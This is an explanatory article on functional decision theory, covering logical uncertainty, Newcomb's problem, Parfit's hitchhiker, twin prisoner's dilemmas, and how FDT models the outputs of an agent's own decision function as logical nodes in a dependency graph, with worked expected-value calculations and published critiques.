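# Logical facts and logical uncertainty in functional decision theory

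## What a logical fact is and why a choice can depend on one

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice according to which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its reasoning computes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put it forward in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories, evidential and causal decision theory. An agent who follows either standard theory compares physical acts, while an agent who follows FDT compares possible outputs of a function. What the function returns is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to reason about that fact before knowing it.

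### Two ways of not knowing

If a coin is under a cup, someone has to lift the cup to find out which side is up, because nobody can work it out by thinking harder. Most people also do not know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, but the definition of pi fixes the answer, and anyone with enough paper and patience can work it out without observing anything new about the world.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the source of the digit example, calls the first kind of unknown empirical and the second logical. It illustrates both with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. She may not know the input, because a coin toss she did not see determined it, or she may not have had time to work out what the program does.

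A *logical fact* is a truth settled by logic or mathematics alone, such as what a given program returns on a given input. *Logical uncertainty* is the uncertainty an agent has about a logical fact because it has not done the computation or cannot do it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. Even a few lines of code could search all texts shorter than a googol (10 to the power of 100) symbols for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about prime numbers. A programmer can understand every line and still not know whether the search would succeed. One of the two results, "proof found" or "no proof found", is logically impossible, but she cannot tell which.

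Most practical ignorance is partly empirical and partly logical. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may lack a measurement of the steel and may also not have finished the calculation.

Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty due to a missing measurement, but not uncertainty due to an unfinished calculation. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ is a theorem, and every statement implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, φ must also have probability 1. If φ is false, the same steps give probability 1 to its negation and 0 to φ, so an agent who obeys the rules can never give φ a probability in between. Yet a person with no quick way of working out a remote digit surely ought to give about 10% to its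 being a 7, as Garrabrant and colleagues also hold. They trace that intuition to the statistician L. J. Savage in 1967, and awareness of the conflict at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1950.

The trouble comes from an idealisation called *logical omniscience*, which assumes that an agent is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes. Jaakko Hintikka identified it in 1962 in formal logics of knowledge. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) says the standard models of these logics treat agents as perfect reasoners. In those models an agent knows whatever holds in every possible world compatible with its information, so it knows every mathematical truth, since those hold in all possible worlds. Robert Stalnaker objected that such an agent could never gain anything by contemplating what it already knew, which would leave philosophers with little to do. *Why Philosophers Should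 Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) repeats the point with approval. An agent can have a lot of information and still not know most of its consequences. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that is certain of a mathematical description picking out exactly which universe it inhabits, but unsure of most of what the description entails.

Logical uncertainty matters when an agent's payoff depends on what some computation returns, and most of all when that computation is the agent's own reasoning. It matters little for a bet on a coin, because the arithmetic is easy and the agent is uncertain only about how the coin will land.

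### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a case predates its computer-based versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box that visibly contains 1,000 dollars and a closed box that contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing can now change the contents.

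| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent conditions on each act, which means treating the act as news about the world and working out the expected payoff given that news. Given one-boxing, the closed box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given two-boxing, the box is 1% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box.

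*Causal decision theory* (CDT) has the agent intervene on the act instead. The agent supposes that it performs the act, lets the act's effects change accordingly, and holds everything else fixed. The act does not cause the contents of the box, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of *p*. The causal agent therefore takes both boxes, and since the predictor can follow this argument, the agent typically gets $1,000.

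The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance, because with these payoffs the evidential calculation favours one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes arrangements that could be accurate enough today by exploiting statistical patterns among people, and argues that taking both boxes is rational in those arrangements. He also says that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

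Much of the debate is about whether the one-boxers' wealth shows that one-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is odd and happens to reward irrationality. Some of them grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, but deny that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor does not care how anyone reasons and responds only to what she expects the agent to do, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. This seems to describe the predictor correctly, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that the rationality of an act depends on what is still unsettled when the agent acts.

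The usual objection to EDT is a case that the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent who follows EDT and would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up the pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more from the act. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single rule on which the agent smokes in this case and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. For that they need a relevant difference between a lesion and a predictor, and they propose that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

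### Two calculators and one sum

Two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, each compute 6288 + 1048. One shows 7336. Anyone who sees that result can be nearly certain that the other shows it too, although no signal has passed between them and neither display caused the other. They agree because 7336 is the sum. The chance that a cosmic ray disturbed one of the circuits makes the inference only slightly less certain.

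Physical systems that compute the same function would all behave differently if the function's output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between the systems and the function *subjunctive dependence*. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not related in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. The relation does not require a shared history either, since aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own would build machines that show the same sum.

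They treat Newcomb's problem the same way. To forecast well, the predictor builds a representation of the agent, in her head, on paper or in a simulation, that goes through the agent's reasoning. The same function therefore runs twice, once in the forecast and once when the agent chooses. An FDT agent asks which output of this function would yield the best outcome. If the function returns "one box", she takes one box, and the predictor has very probably filled it. If it returns "both", she takes both, and the closed box is very probably empty. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as under EDT. The two theories differ in the smoking case. The cancer computes nothing, so an FDT agent holds its probability fixed whatever she decides, and she smokes.

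She reasons that the predictor's forecast yesterday and her act today both depend on one logical fact, the output of her decision function. She does not claim that her act changes the past forecast.

Neal also arrives at one-boxing, without such dependence, but only for predictors who are almost never wrong. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious on a functionalist view of the mind. The person deciding could not tell whether she was the simulated agent or the original, so her choice might cause the prediction in the ordinary sense, and CDT would then recommend taking one box. His disagreement with FDT may be smaller than it looks for his realistic predictors, who might use information such as age and course grades. A prediction based on age is more like the lesion than a second calculator, so it is far from obvious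 that an FDT agent would take one box there either.

### Supposing the impossible and estimating the unknown

FDT's question is hard to make sense of because a deterministic function has exactly one output on a given input. If the agent's function returns "one box", it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so returning "both", or any other alternative she considers, is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, concede that asking what would happen if such a procedure selected a different action looks ill-defined at first glance. Classical logic can't answer the question, because a contradiction implies every statement, including that the box is full, that it is empty, and that the agent leaves with a billion dollars. A logically omniscient agent who knew her own program and its input would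 already know her act, and would give every other act probability zero. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the conditional probability of any result given an act of probability zero is 0/0.

This difficulty comes from two separate problems. The first is to say what else would be true if a function returned something it does not return. A conditional like this, whose "if" clause is logically impossible, is called a *counterpossible*, and philosophers have offered several theories of counterpossibles. The second is to say how probable each mathematical claim is for an agent who has neither proved nor refuted it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction for this second problem.

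Estimating how likely a logical claim is and working out what would follow if it were true are different problems, as an example from Soares and Fallenstein shows. Computer scientists do not know whether P = NP, that is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP, much of the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. Suppose that someone proves tomorrow that P is not equal to NP. The probability of P = NP drops to zero, but the conditional about cryptography still seems true, and someone still has to explain why it is better than the conditional that if P = NP, cryptography would be perfectly safe. Similarly, a person can assign 10% to a remote digit of pi being a 7 without having any view about what else in mathematics, or in the world, would be different if it were. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly list logical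 counterfactuals and logical uncertainty as separate open problems, the first under decision theory and the second under the modelling of the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that supposition or its opposite is probably a contradiction. This is decent evidence that people can cope with logical uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they can handle counterpossibles, because a number theorist who supposes the conjecture is false does not know whether her supposition is impossible. An FDT agent starts in much the same position, because she has not finished deliberating and does not yet know what her function returns. But to decide what to do, she needs to know what the predictor would have put in the box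 for each possible output, and a probability for each output would not tell her that. Here Yudkowsky and Soares can appeal only to the fact that people often notice when others are predicting them, and manage to think sensibly about how their choices bear on those predictions. That suggests workable heuristics exist, but does not show what a correct general method would be.

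## How functional decision theory puts mathematical outputs into its model

Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what would follow if a function returned a different output, so they write the answers into the agent's model beforehand. The model has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions and a graph that shows what else changes when one of those outputs changes. An agent can then work out what FDT recommends with the kind of calculation that causal decision theorists already use.

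### One formula, three readings

EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility measures how much she wants an outcome, and in these examples one dollar counts as one unit. For each action, she multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability that the action would lead to it, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an action, *x* is everything she has observed so far, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The hooked arrow means "if I did *a*, then *o* would result". Yudkowsky and Soares adapt the formula from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. They attribute the whole disagreement between the three theories to how the arrow is interpreted, which they can do because a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce leaves that interpretation open.

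Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that the probabilities in the formula are answers to the question of what would happen if the agent's decision function returned a given action. The theories disagree about these answers, so the probabilities can't be taken for granted.

On the evidential reading, P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the ordinary conditional probability of *o* given *a* and *x*. Causal and functional decision theorists both reject this reading. Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she is still deciding and there is no such stranger, taking the $1 would leave her with $99 less than taking the $100. She needs to know what her act would change, and CDT and FDT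 give different accounts of that.

On either account, the agent starts from a model of the world and makes an altered copy of it for each action. She calculates the expected utility in each copy and takes the action with the highest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these copies to notes on scratch paper. The agent need not believe them, and they need not describe possible worlds. FDT relies on this because in all but one of its copies, a function gives an output that it cannot actually give.

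### From acts to logical nodes

In CDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formalise it, the model is a pair (*P*, *G*), where *P* is a probability distribution over a set of variables and *G* is a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent makes the altered copies with an *intervention*, an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced and wrote as "do". The operation is easiest to see in a model where each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes and some random noise. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that one deletes the chosen variable's equation and replaces the variable with a fixed value in all the other equations. Variables downstream may then change, while variables upstream stay the same.

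The causal agent's rule is then:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* with the highest E[V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*]

E stands for expected value, V for the utility of the outcome, ACT for the agent's physical act and OBS for her observations. The agent conditions on her observations, sets ACT to each available action in turn, and compares the resulting expected utilities.

An FDT agent's *P* also contains variables, called *logical nodes*, that stand for the outputs of mathematical functions. One might represent the value of 6288 + 1048, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that it should "hopefully" have most of its probability on 7336. An agent who has not done the sum can spread her probability over several values. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of logical objects to simplify the exposition and take no position on whether computations exist in any deeper sense.

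The agent also needs a way to suppose that a logical node has a given value. A preliminary version of FDT does this with an operator called "true", which takes a logical sentence and updates *P* to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. For example, P(Riemann | true(not twin primes)) would be the agent's probability for the Riemann hypothesis, supposing that the twin prime conjecture is false. The agent would choose the action *a* with the highest E[V | true("FDT(*P*, *x*)" = *a*)].

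Yudkowsky and Soares immediately drop this version because it is unclear how to define the "true" operator. The operator would have to determine, from only a sentence and a probability distribution, which other mathematical and physical claims would still hold if the sentence were true. A probability distribution records how strongly an agent believes each claim and how her beliefs vary together, but not which claims depend on which. Pearl's operation gets that information from the graph *G*, which the "true" operator does not have.

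In a footnote they consider conditioning as an alternative. Some functional decision theorists hope that a theory of counterpossibles will show how to condition on logical facts. An agent could then choose the action *a* with the highest E[V | "FDT(*P*, *x*)" = *a*], which would be an evidential version of FDT. But nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, and the agent would need to condition on such a sentence for every action except the one she ends up taking.

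So they make the dependence structure an input, just as CDT takes the causal structure as an input. *G* becomes a *dependency graph*, whose arrows show logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation. Pearl's operation can then do the rest, and the result is equation (4) of their paper:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* with the highest E[V | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*)]

The quotation marks mark the name of a node in the model (the original underlines the inputs instead). The agent finds the node that stands for the output of her own decision procedure, sets it to one of her available actions, and recomputes everything downstream in *G*. She repeats this for every action and outputs the one with the highest expected utility.

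### A variable named after its own model

The same expression appears on both sides of equation (4), and Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to confuse the two uses. The expression on the left is the action that the agent produces, while the one on the right is a variable in her model that she manipulates in order to produce an action. The variable's name includes *P* and *G*, even though the variable is itself a part of *P* and *G*.

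A finite model can include a full description of itself without storing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. The logician Stephen Kleene showed how in 1938. According to his second recursion theorem, for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that does exactly what the procedure would do if given that program's own text. Programmers call the technique "quining" and use it to write programs that print themselves. Such a program consists of a template with a gap in it and an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The filled template is the program's own text. The program can rebuild this text whenever it needs it, so it doesn't have to store a complete copy of itself inside itself.

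The agent can compute her procedure's output without already knowing it, which answers the other worry, that the calculation is circular. She can use a variable for a number she doesn't know, as people do when they write *n* for the answer to an unfinished sum. In equation (4) she never looks up the node's true value or runs her own procedure inside the model. She sets the node to each action in a finite list and compares the results, and the procedure outputs the action with the best result.

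Kleene's theorem thus makes the self-reference harmless, but it guarantees only that the agent can refer to the right function. It doesn't determine which arrows should lead out of the node, and the recommendation depends on those arrows.

### The calculation in Newcomb's problem

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, the logical node has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction also depends on a variable ACCURATE, which is true with probability 0.99. The prediction determines whether the closed box is full, and the box's contents and her act together determine the payoff.

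No arrow runs from the logical node to ACCURATE, so the predictor stays 99% reliable whichever value the agent tries for that node. This structure reflects the assumption that the predictor is equally reliable for one-boxers and two-boxers, which Neal lists among the conditions of the problem.

The agent first sets the node to "one box". Her act is then to take only the closed box, which is full unless the predictor erred:

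0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Then she sets the node to "both". Now the closed box is full only if the predictor erred:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

The first figure is higher, so the procedure outputs "one box". An evidential agent arrives at the same two numbers by conditioning. (The paper prints $999,000 for her one-boxing value, which must be a slip, since the probabilities and payoffs are the same.)

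An FDT agent's forecast of her own choice doesn't affect her decision. Even if she is almost certain that she will take one box, the intervention overwrites that belief. But an evidential agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can't condition on taking one, because that event has probability zero, so she takes both.

A common objection is that an FDT agent who is sure she will one-box is also 99% sure that the box is full, so she should take the extra thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can only evaluate taking both boxes by setting the node to "both", and that this lowers the probability of a full box from 0.99 to 0.01. They compare holding the prediction fixed, as causal decision theorists do, to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. The reply correctly describes what equation (4) computes, but it won't persuade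 anyone who thinks that the arrow from the node to the prediction should play no part in a choice.

Evidential and causal agents can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem for the smoking case from the debate over EDT by renaming the variables, so that the prediction becomes the cancer and a full box becomes survival. An FDT agent has to draw a new graph, because an arrow leads from her decision function to the prediction but none leads to the cancer.

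The lesion works by making people love smoking, so Yudkowsky and Soares give the graph two logical nodes, one for the decision function of an agent who enjoys smoking and one for that of an agent who does not. The lesion determines which node controls the act. If *p* is the probability of the lesion, an agent with the smoker's preferences gains *p* × $1,000 by setting her node to "smoke", and her probability of cancer stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the example is badly confused, because the agent must not know her own desires, and they advise philosophers to abandon it. Even so, the comparison isolates the role of *G*. The correlations and payoffs are the same in both problems, so an evidential agent cannot tell them apart. An FDT agent treats them differently only because her graphs differ.

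In most everyday decisions, the three theories agree. If other things correlate with an agent's act only because the act causes them, she calculates the same expected utility whether she conditions on the act, intervenes on it, or intervenes on the logical node.

### Observations and Parfit's hitchhiker

The causal agent's rule contains the term OBS = *x*, but in FDT's rule, equation (4), the observation appears only in the name of the node. An FDT agent who observes *x* intervenes on "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)", and if she observes *y* instead, she intervenes on "FDT(*P*, *G*, *y*)". She responds to evidence by changing where in the graph she intervenes, without ruling out the scenarios that the evidence contradicts.

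A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the consequences. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and leaves behind anyone she thinks is lying. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent has reached the city, should she pay?

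Causal and evidential agents both condition on already being safe in the city. Paying would then cost them $1,000 and gain them nothing, so they refuse. If they can foresee this while still in the desert, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there.

An FDT agent in the city intervenes on the node for what her procedure outputs there. The driver's judgement in the desert was a forecast of that output, so it is downstream of the node. Yudkowsky and Soares do not work out this case numerically, but equation (4) gives the following values.

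| Node set to | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver errs (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescued, pays: −$1,000 | Left behind: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | Left behind: −$1,000,000 | Rescued, pays nothing: $0 | −$990,000 |

The agent pays. To evaluate refusing, she imagines that she is probably still in the desert, although she can see the city around her.

They do calculate the expected values for a variant of Newcomb's problem with the same structure but transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent's model has separate nodes for seeing a full box and seeing an empty one. Let *q* be the agent's probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. When the agent sees that the second box is full, she values taking only that box at $990,000 + $10*q*,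 which for every value of *q* is more than the $10,010 + $990*q* she assigns to taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend these results by pointing out that causal and evidential agents, if warned in time, would bind themselves to pay the driver. An FDT agent behaves as if she had bound herself, without needing a warning or a way to do so. One objection is that she is already safe and gets nothing for her $1,000. Equation (4) is no answer to this objection, because leaving out OBS = *x* presupposes that an agent should judge an output by how she fares across all the situations she might have been in.

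That commitment can be expensive. In one example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about the agent, costing her $1,000,000, unless she pays him $1,000. He starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Suppose he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. She refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she will lose $1,000,000. She would pay only if his error rate were above 0.1%.

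In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to choose a *policy*, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and then look up the action for what she has observed. They set this version aside for simplicity, since as far as they can tell it matters only in some problems with several agents. In a simple example, one copy of an agent sees a red light and another copy sees a green one. They can't communicate, and they win a prize only if one says "A" and the other says "B". Under equation (4), the copy who sees red sets only the node for red. If she thinks "A" and "B" are equally likely at the node for green, both answers look equally good to her. The other copy is in the same position, so if both break ties alphabetically, both say "A" and lose. An agent who chooses a policy can pick "A on red, B on green" and win.

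### What the logical node adds

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, by intervening on a logical node and by not conditioning on observations. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the effects of these changes. Their models include a variable for the agent's decision rule, which maps each possible observation to an act, and the prediction depends on this rule. For simplicity, they treat FDT as choosing the rule. They also consider an "updateless" version of CDT, which chooses a rule without conditioning on observations but uses only ordinary causal dependence, and an "updateful" version of FDT, which uses logical dependence and conditions on observations.

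Besides the two Newcomb problems, Yudkowsky and Soares use a third test case, a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. In their version, each agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
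| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

On this analysis, neither Newcomb problem requires logical nodes. If the predictor based her forecast on the agent's decision rule, the rule is an ordinary cause of the forecast, and an agent who chooses rules will take one box for purely causal reasons.

Sjölander gets a similar result with a variable for the decision theory a person follows. He likens it to the node for the decision algorithm that *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses to present FDT. His variable, however, stands for an ordinary fact about a person, which a predictor might pick up from her eye movements or body language. He asks which theory a policy-maker should spread through a population, for instance by education. With the usual payoffs, the policy-maker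 should prefer a theory that recommends one box if switching people to it lowers the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. This calculation uses no mathematical variable. But the policy-maker's question is different from the agent's, and a causal agent in Sjölander's model still takes both boxes.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent facing her twin can understand a change to her own policy in two ways. She can imagine that her source code compiled differently only on her own machine, which would not affect her twin, or that it compiles differently wherever it is run, which would change her twin's policy too. On the second reading, equation (4) gives $1,000,000 for "cooperate" and $1,000 for "defect". The strongest case for logical nodes therefore comes from problems like this one, where two systems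 run the same computation and neither influences the other.

### What the theory takes as given

An agent can apply equation (4) only if she already has *P* and *G*. *P* must include probabilities for the outputs of mathematical functions, and the equation puts no conditions on where they come from. *G* must correctly show everything that would change with the node she sets. In the worked examples, Yudkowsky and Soares supply the smallest model that accurately captures each problem. They acknowledge that in a realistic model, with a variable for each of the agent's beliefs, maximising over all possible actions would be intractable.

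CDT also takes a graph as an input, but Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could, in principle, find agents in the same situation, randomly assign them acts in a way no predictor could foresee, and record how they fare. Nobody knows of a corresponding experiment for a function's output. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what the theory requires her to know. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, by a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, accepts that the theory may be under-defined and proposes building well-defined variants that achieve its aims.

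Yudkowsky and Soares say that equation (4) has shakier philosophical foundations than its causal counterpart. They do not know how to construct a graph of subjunctive dependence, or whether Pearl's framework can represent one satisfactorily. They call working out how to infer this structure from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

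## Deciding which processes compute the same function

The arrows from a logical node are easy to place when the only other systems are pocket calculators, because calculators were designed to add. In most situations, an agent has only circuits, brains or lines of code to examine. Before she can use equation (4), she has to work out which of these compute her decision function, which compute something that depends on it, and which merely tend to agree with it.

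### Copies, disguised copies and imperfect models

Soares and Fallenstein ask what it would take to construct the graph from a description of the environment. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A causal agent already faces part of this task. An accurate description of the world would list transistors or neurons, not a single item called "the agent's act", so someone has to decide which parts count as the act. This becomes hard if the agent runs on several machines at once. For a logical graph, someone also has to distinguish algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and recognise when the same algorithm runs in two places. The opponent's program may be written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled to make it unreadable. Rice's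 theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. An agent needs answers only for the programs she meets, so the theorem does not make her task hopeless, but she can't count on a mechanical test.

Two programs can give the same answer without computing the same function. A program that cooperates with everyone gives the same answer as an agent who cooperates, but it would have cooperated even if she had defected. Her graph should therefore have no arrow from her node to that program.

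Now suppose that the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A method that could only detect perfect copies of her algorithm would not be enough to produce the right graph. Soares and Fallenstein want one arrow to the opponent's act from the agent's logical node and another from a random variable that determines whether the opponent matches her. With both arrows in place, the expected payoffs are:

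Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

For a match rate *m*, cooperating is worth 2*m* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*m*, so the agent should cooperate whenever *m* is above 75%.

If she leaves out the arrow from her node, the opponent in her model cooperates with some fixed probability *p* whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Since defecting is worth exactly 1 more for every value of *p*, she defects and earns 1.4 on average, when she could have earned 1.6 by cooperating.

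Soares and Fallenstein think such partial predictors could matter in practice. An artificial agent might face its own programmers in a prisoner's dilemma, and because they know its inner workings, they can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to cooperate, the same formulas give 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

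Even when every algorithm has its own node, the agent needs to know how changing one node affects the others. The effect is clear when an opponent's program refers to her output, but much less clear when an algorithm correlates with hers without referring to it, or when another agent acts on an imperfect model of her. Soares and Fallenstein offer no rule for these cases and turn instead to proof search, which does not require anyone to locate the agent's copies.

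### Near copies in *Cheating Death in Damascus*

Levinstein and Soares rely on such arrows throughout *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In the case that gives the paper its name, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay for free or flee to Aleppo for $1, and she values her life at $1,000. Death chose a city yesterday after predicting her choice perfectly, and she dies if they are in the same city.

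A causal agent has a reason to flee if she expects to stay, and to stay if she expects to flee. On Joyce's version of CDT, her deliberation settles when she assigns a 50.05% probability to staying. She dies either way, and sometimes she also pays the dollar to flee. An FDT agent's graph has arrows from her decision function to both her own location and Death's. She concludes that she will die in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar.

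In a variant with free travel to Aleppo, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 to her overall, because she would get to talk to the gods, while surviving there is worth −$1. In either city, surviving is worth $1,000 and dying is worth nothing. For any fixed location of Death, both cities are better than the mountain, so a causal agent never climbs and always ends up with nothing. An FDT agent expects Death wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets $500.

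These results assume that Death runs a copy or near copy of the agent's decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares admit that near copies are a problem, because FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms if the output of a predictor's decent but imperfect approximation of the agent is to vary with the agent's own output, as they want. They write that no full theory of such similarity exists, and that FDT needs a better-developed one to succeed unless someone finds another way to specify FDT. They set the problem aside because they think it is clear which dependencies hold in the cases they discuss.

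One of those cases, from the philosopher Andy Egan, is less clear. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she does not want to die. Levinstein and Soares say that an FDT agent could model this in several ways. They prefer a graph with an arrow from her decision function to whether she is a psychopath, on the grounds that psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways. If she sets her node to "press", she is a psychopath, so she refrains. A footnote mentions another model, in which psychopathy influences the act but does not depend on the decision function, so pressing the button would not make her a psychopath. The choice between these graphs depends on what psychopathy is, which mathematics can't settle.

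Sjölander makes the related complaint that decision theorists more broadly tend to treat causal diagrams as heuristic devices rather than formal mathematical objects, and he questions how rigorous conclusions drawn from them can be. The worry is greater for logical arrows, since the diagram is often the only statement of what depends on what.

### Two imperfect versions of one theory

Levinstein and Soares also say that an FDT agent would cooperate with a psychological twin who runs "a close approximation of" her algorithm. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022), a forum essay, objects that they never explain why a close approximation would be enough, and argues that two realistic FDT agents would defect against each other.

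The argument starts from the fact that no real agent can carry out FDT's calculations in full, so each agent has to approximate them. Agents with different resources will probably use different approximations. A logical node stands for one precisely specified function, so different approximations have different nodes. Both nodes are downstream of the ideal theory, but neither is downstream of the other. When the agent intervenes on her own node, she changes nothing upstream of it. She therefore has no effect on her twin, and defecting gives her the higher expected payoff.

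Much depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose, for illustration, that the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and that each twin independently follows the recommendation with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The twins then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This is a closer match than with the 80% opponent, but an agent who intervenes on her own node still defects. If she conditions on her act instead, cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. The essay therefore favours a version of the theory that uses conditional probabilities.

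One could reply that the twins might be running exactly the same approximation. The essay dismisses this as too improbable, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. But how probable it has to be depends on the payoffs. Let *s* be the probability that the twins run the same computation, and suppose that their acts are otherwise unconnected. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating beats defecting by 2*s* − 1, so the agent should cooperate only if *s* is above 50%. With the $1,000,000 and $1,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares use, *s* only has to be above 0.1%. It might well be that high for two agents running the same commercial software.

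The essay also lets each node stand for everything an approximation would recommend in every possible situation, so two approximations that disagree about a single remote case have different nodes. In equation (4), however, the node stands for the output on one input, and two agents could handle a simple prisoner's dilemma identically while differing on harder problems. The essay considers a similar reply and objects that the agents would have to divide up the possible situations in exactly the same way. This objection has less force against equation (4), where each input already has its own node. But equation (4) creates a similar difficulty even without approximation. The node's name includes the agent's own *P* and *G*, so two perfect FDT reasoners with different memories have different nodes.

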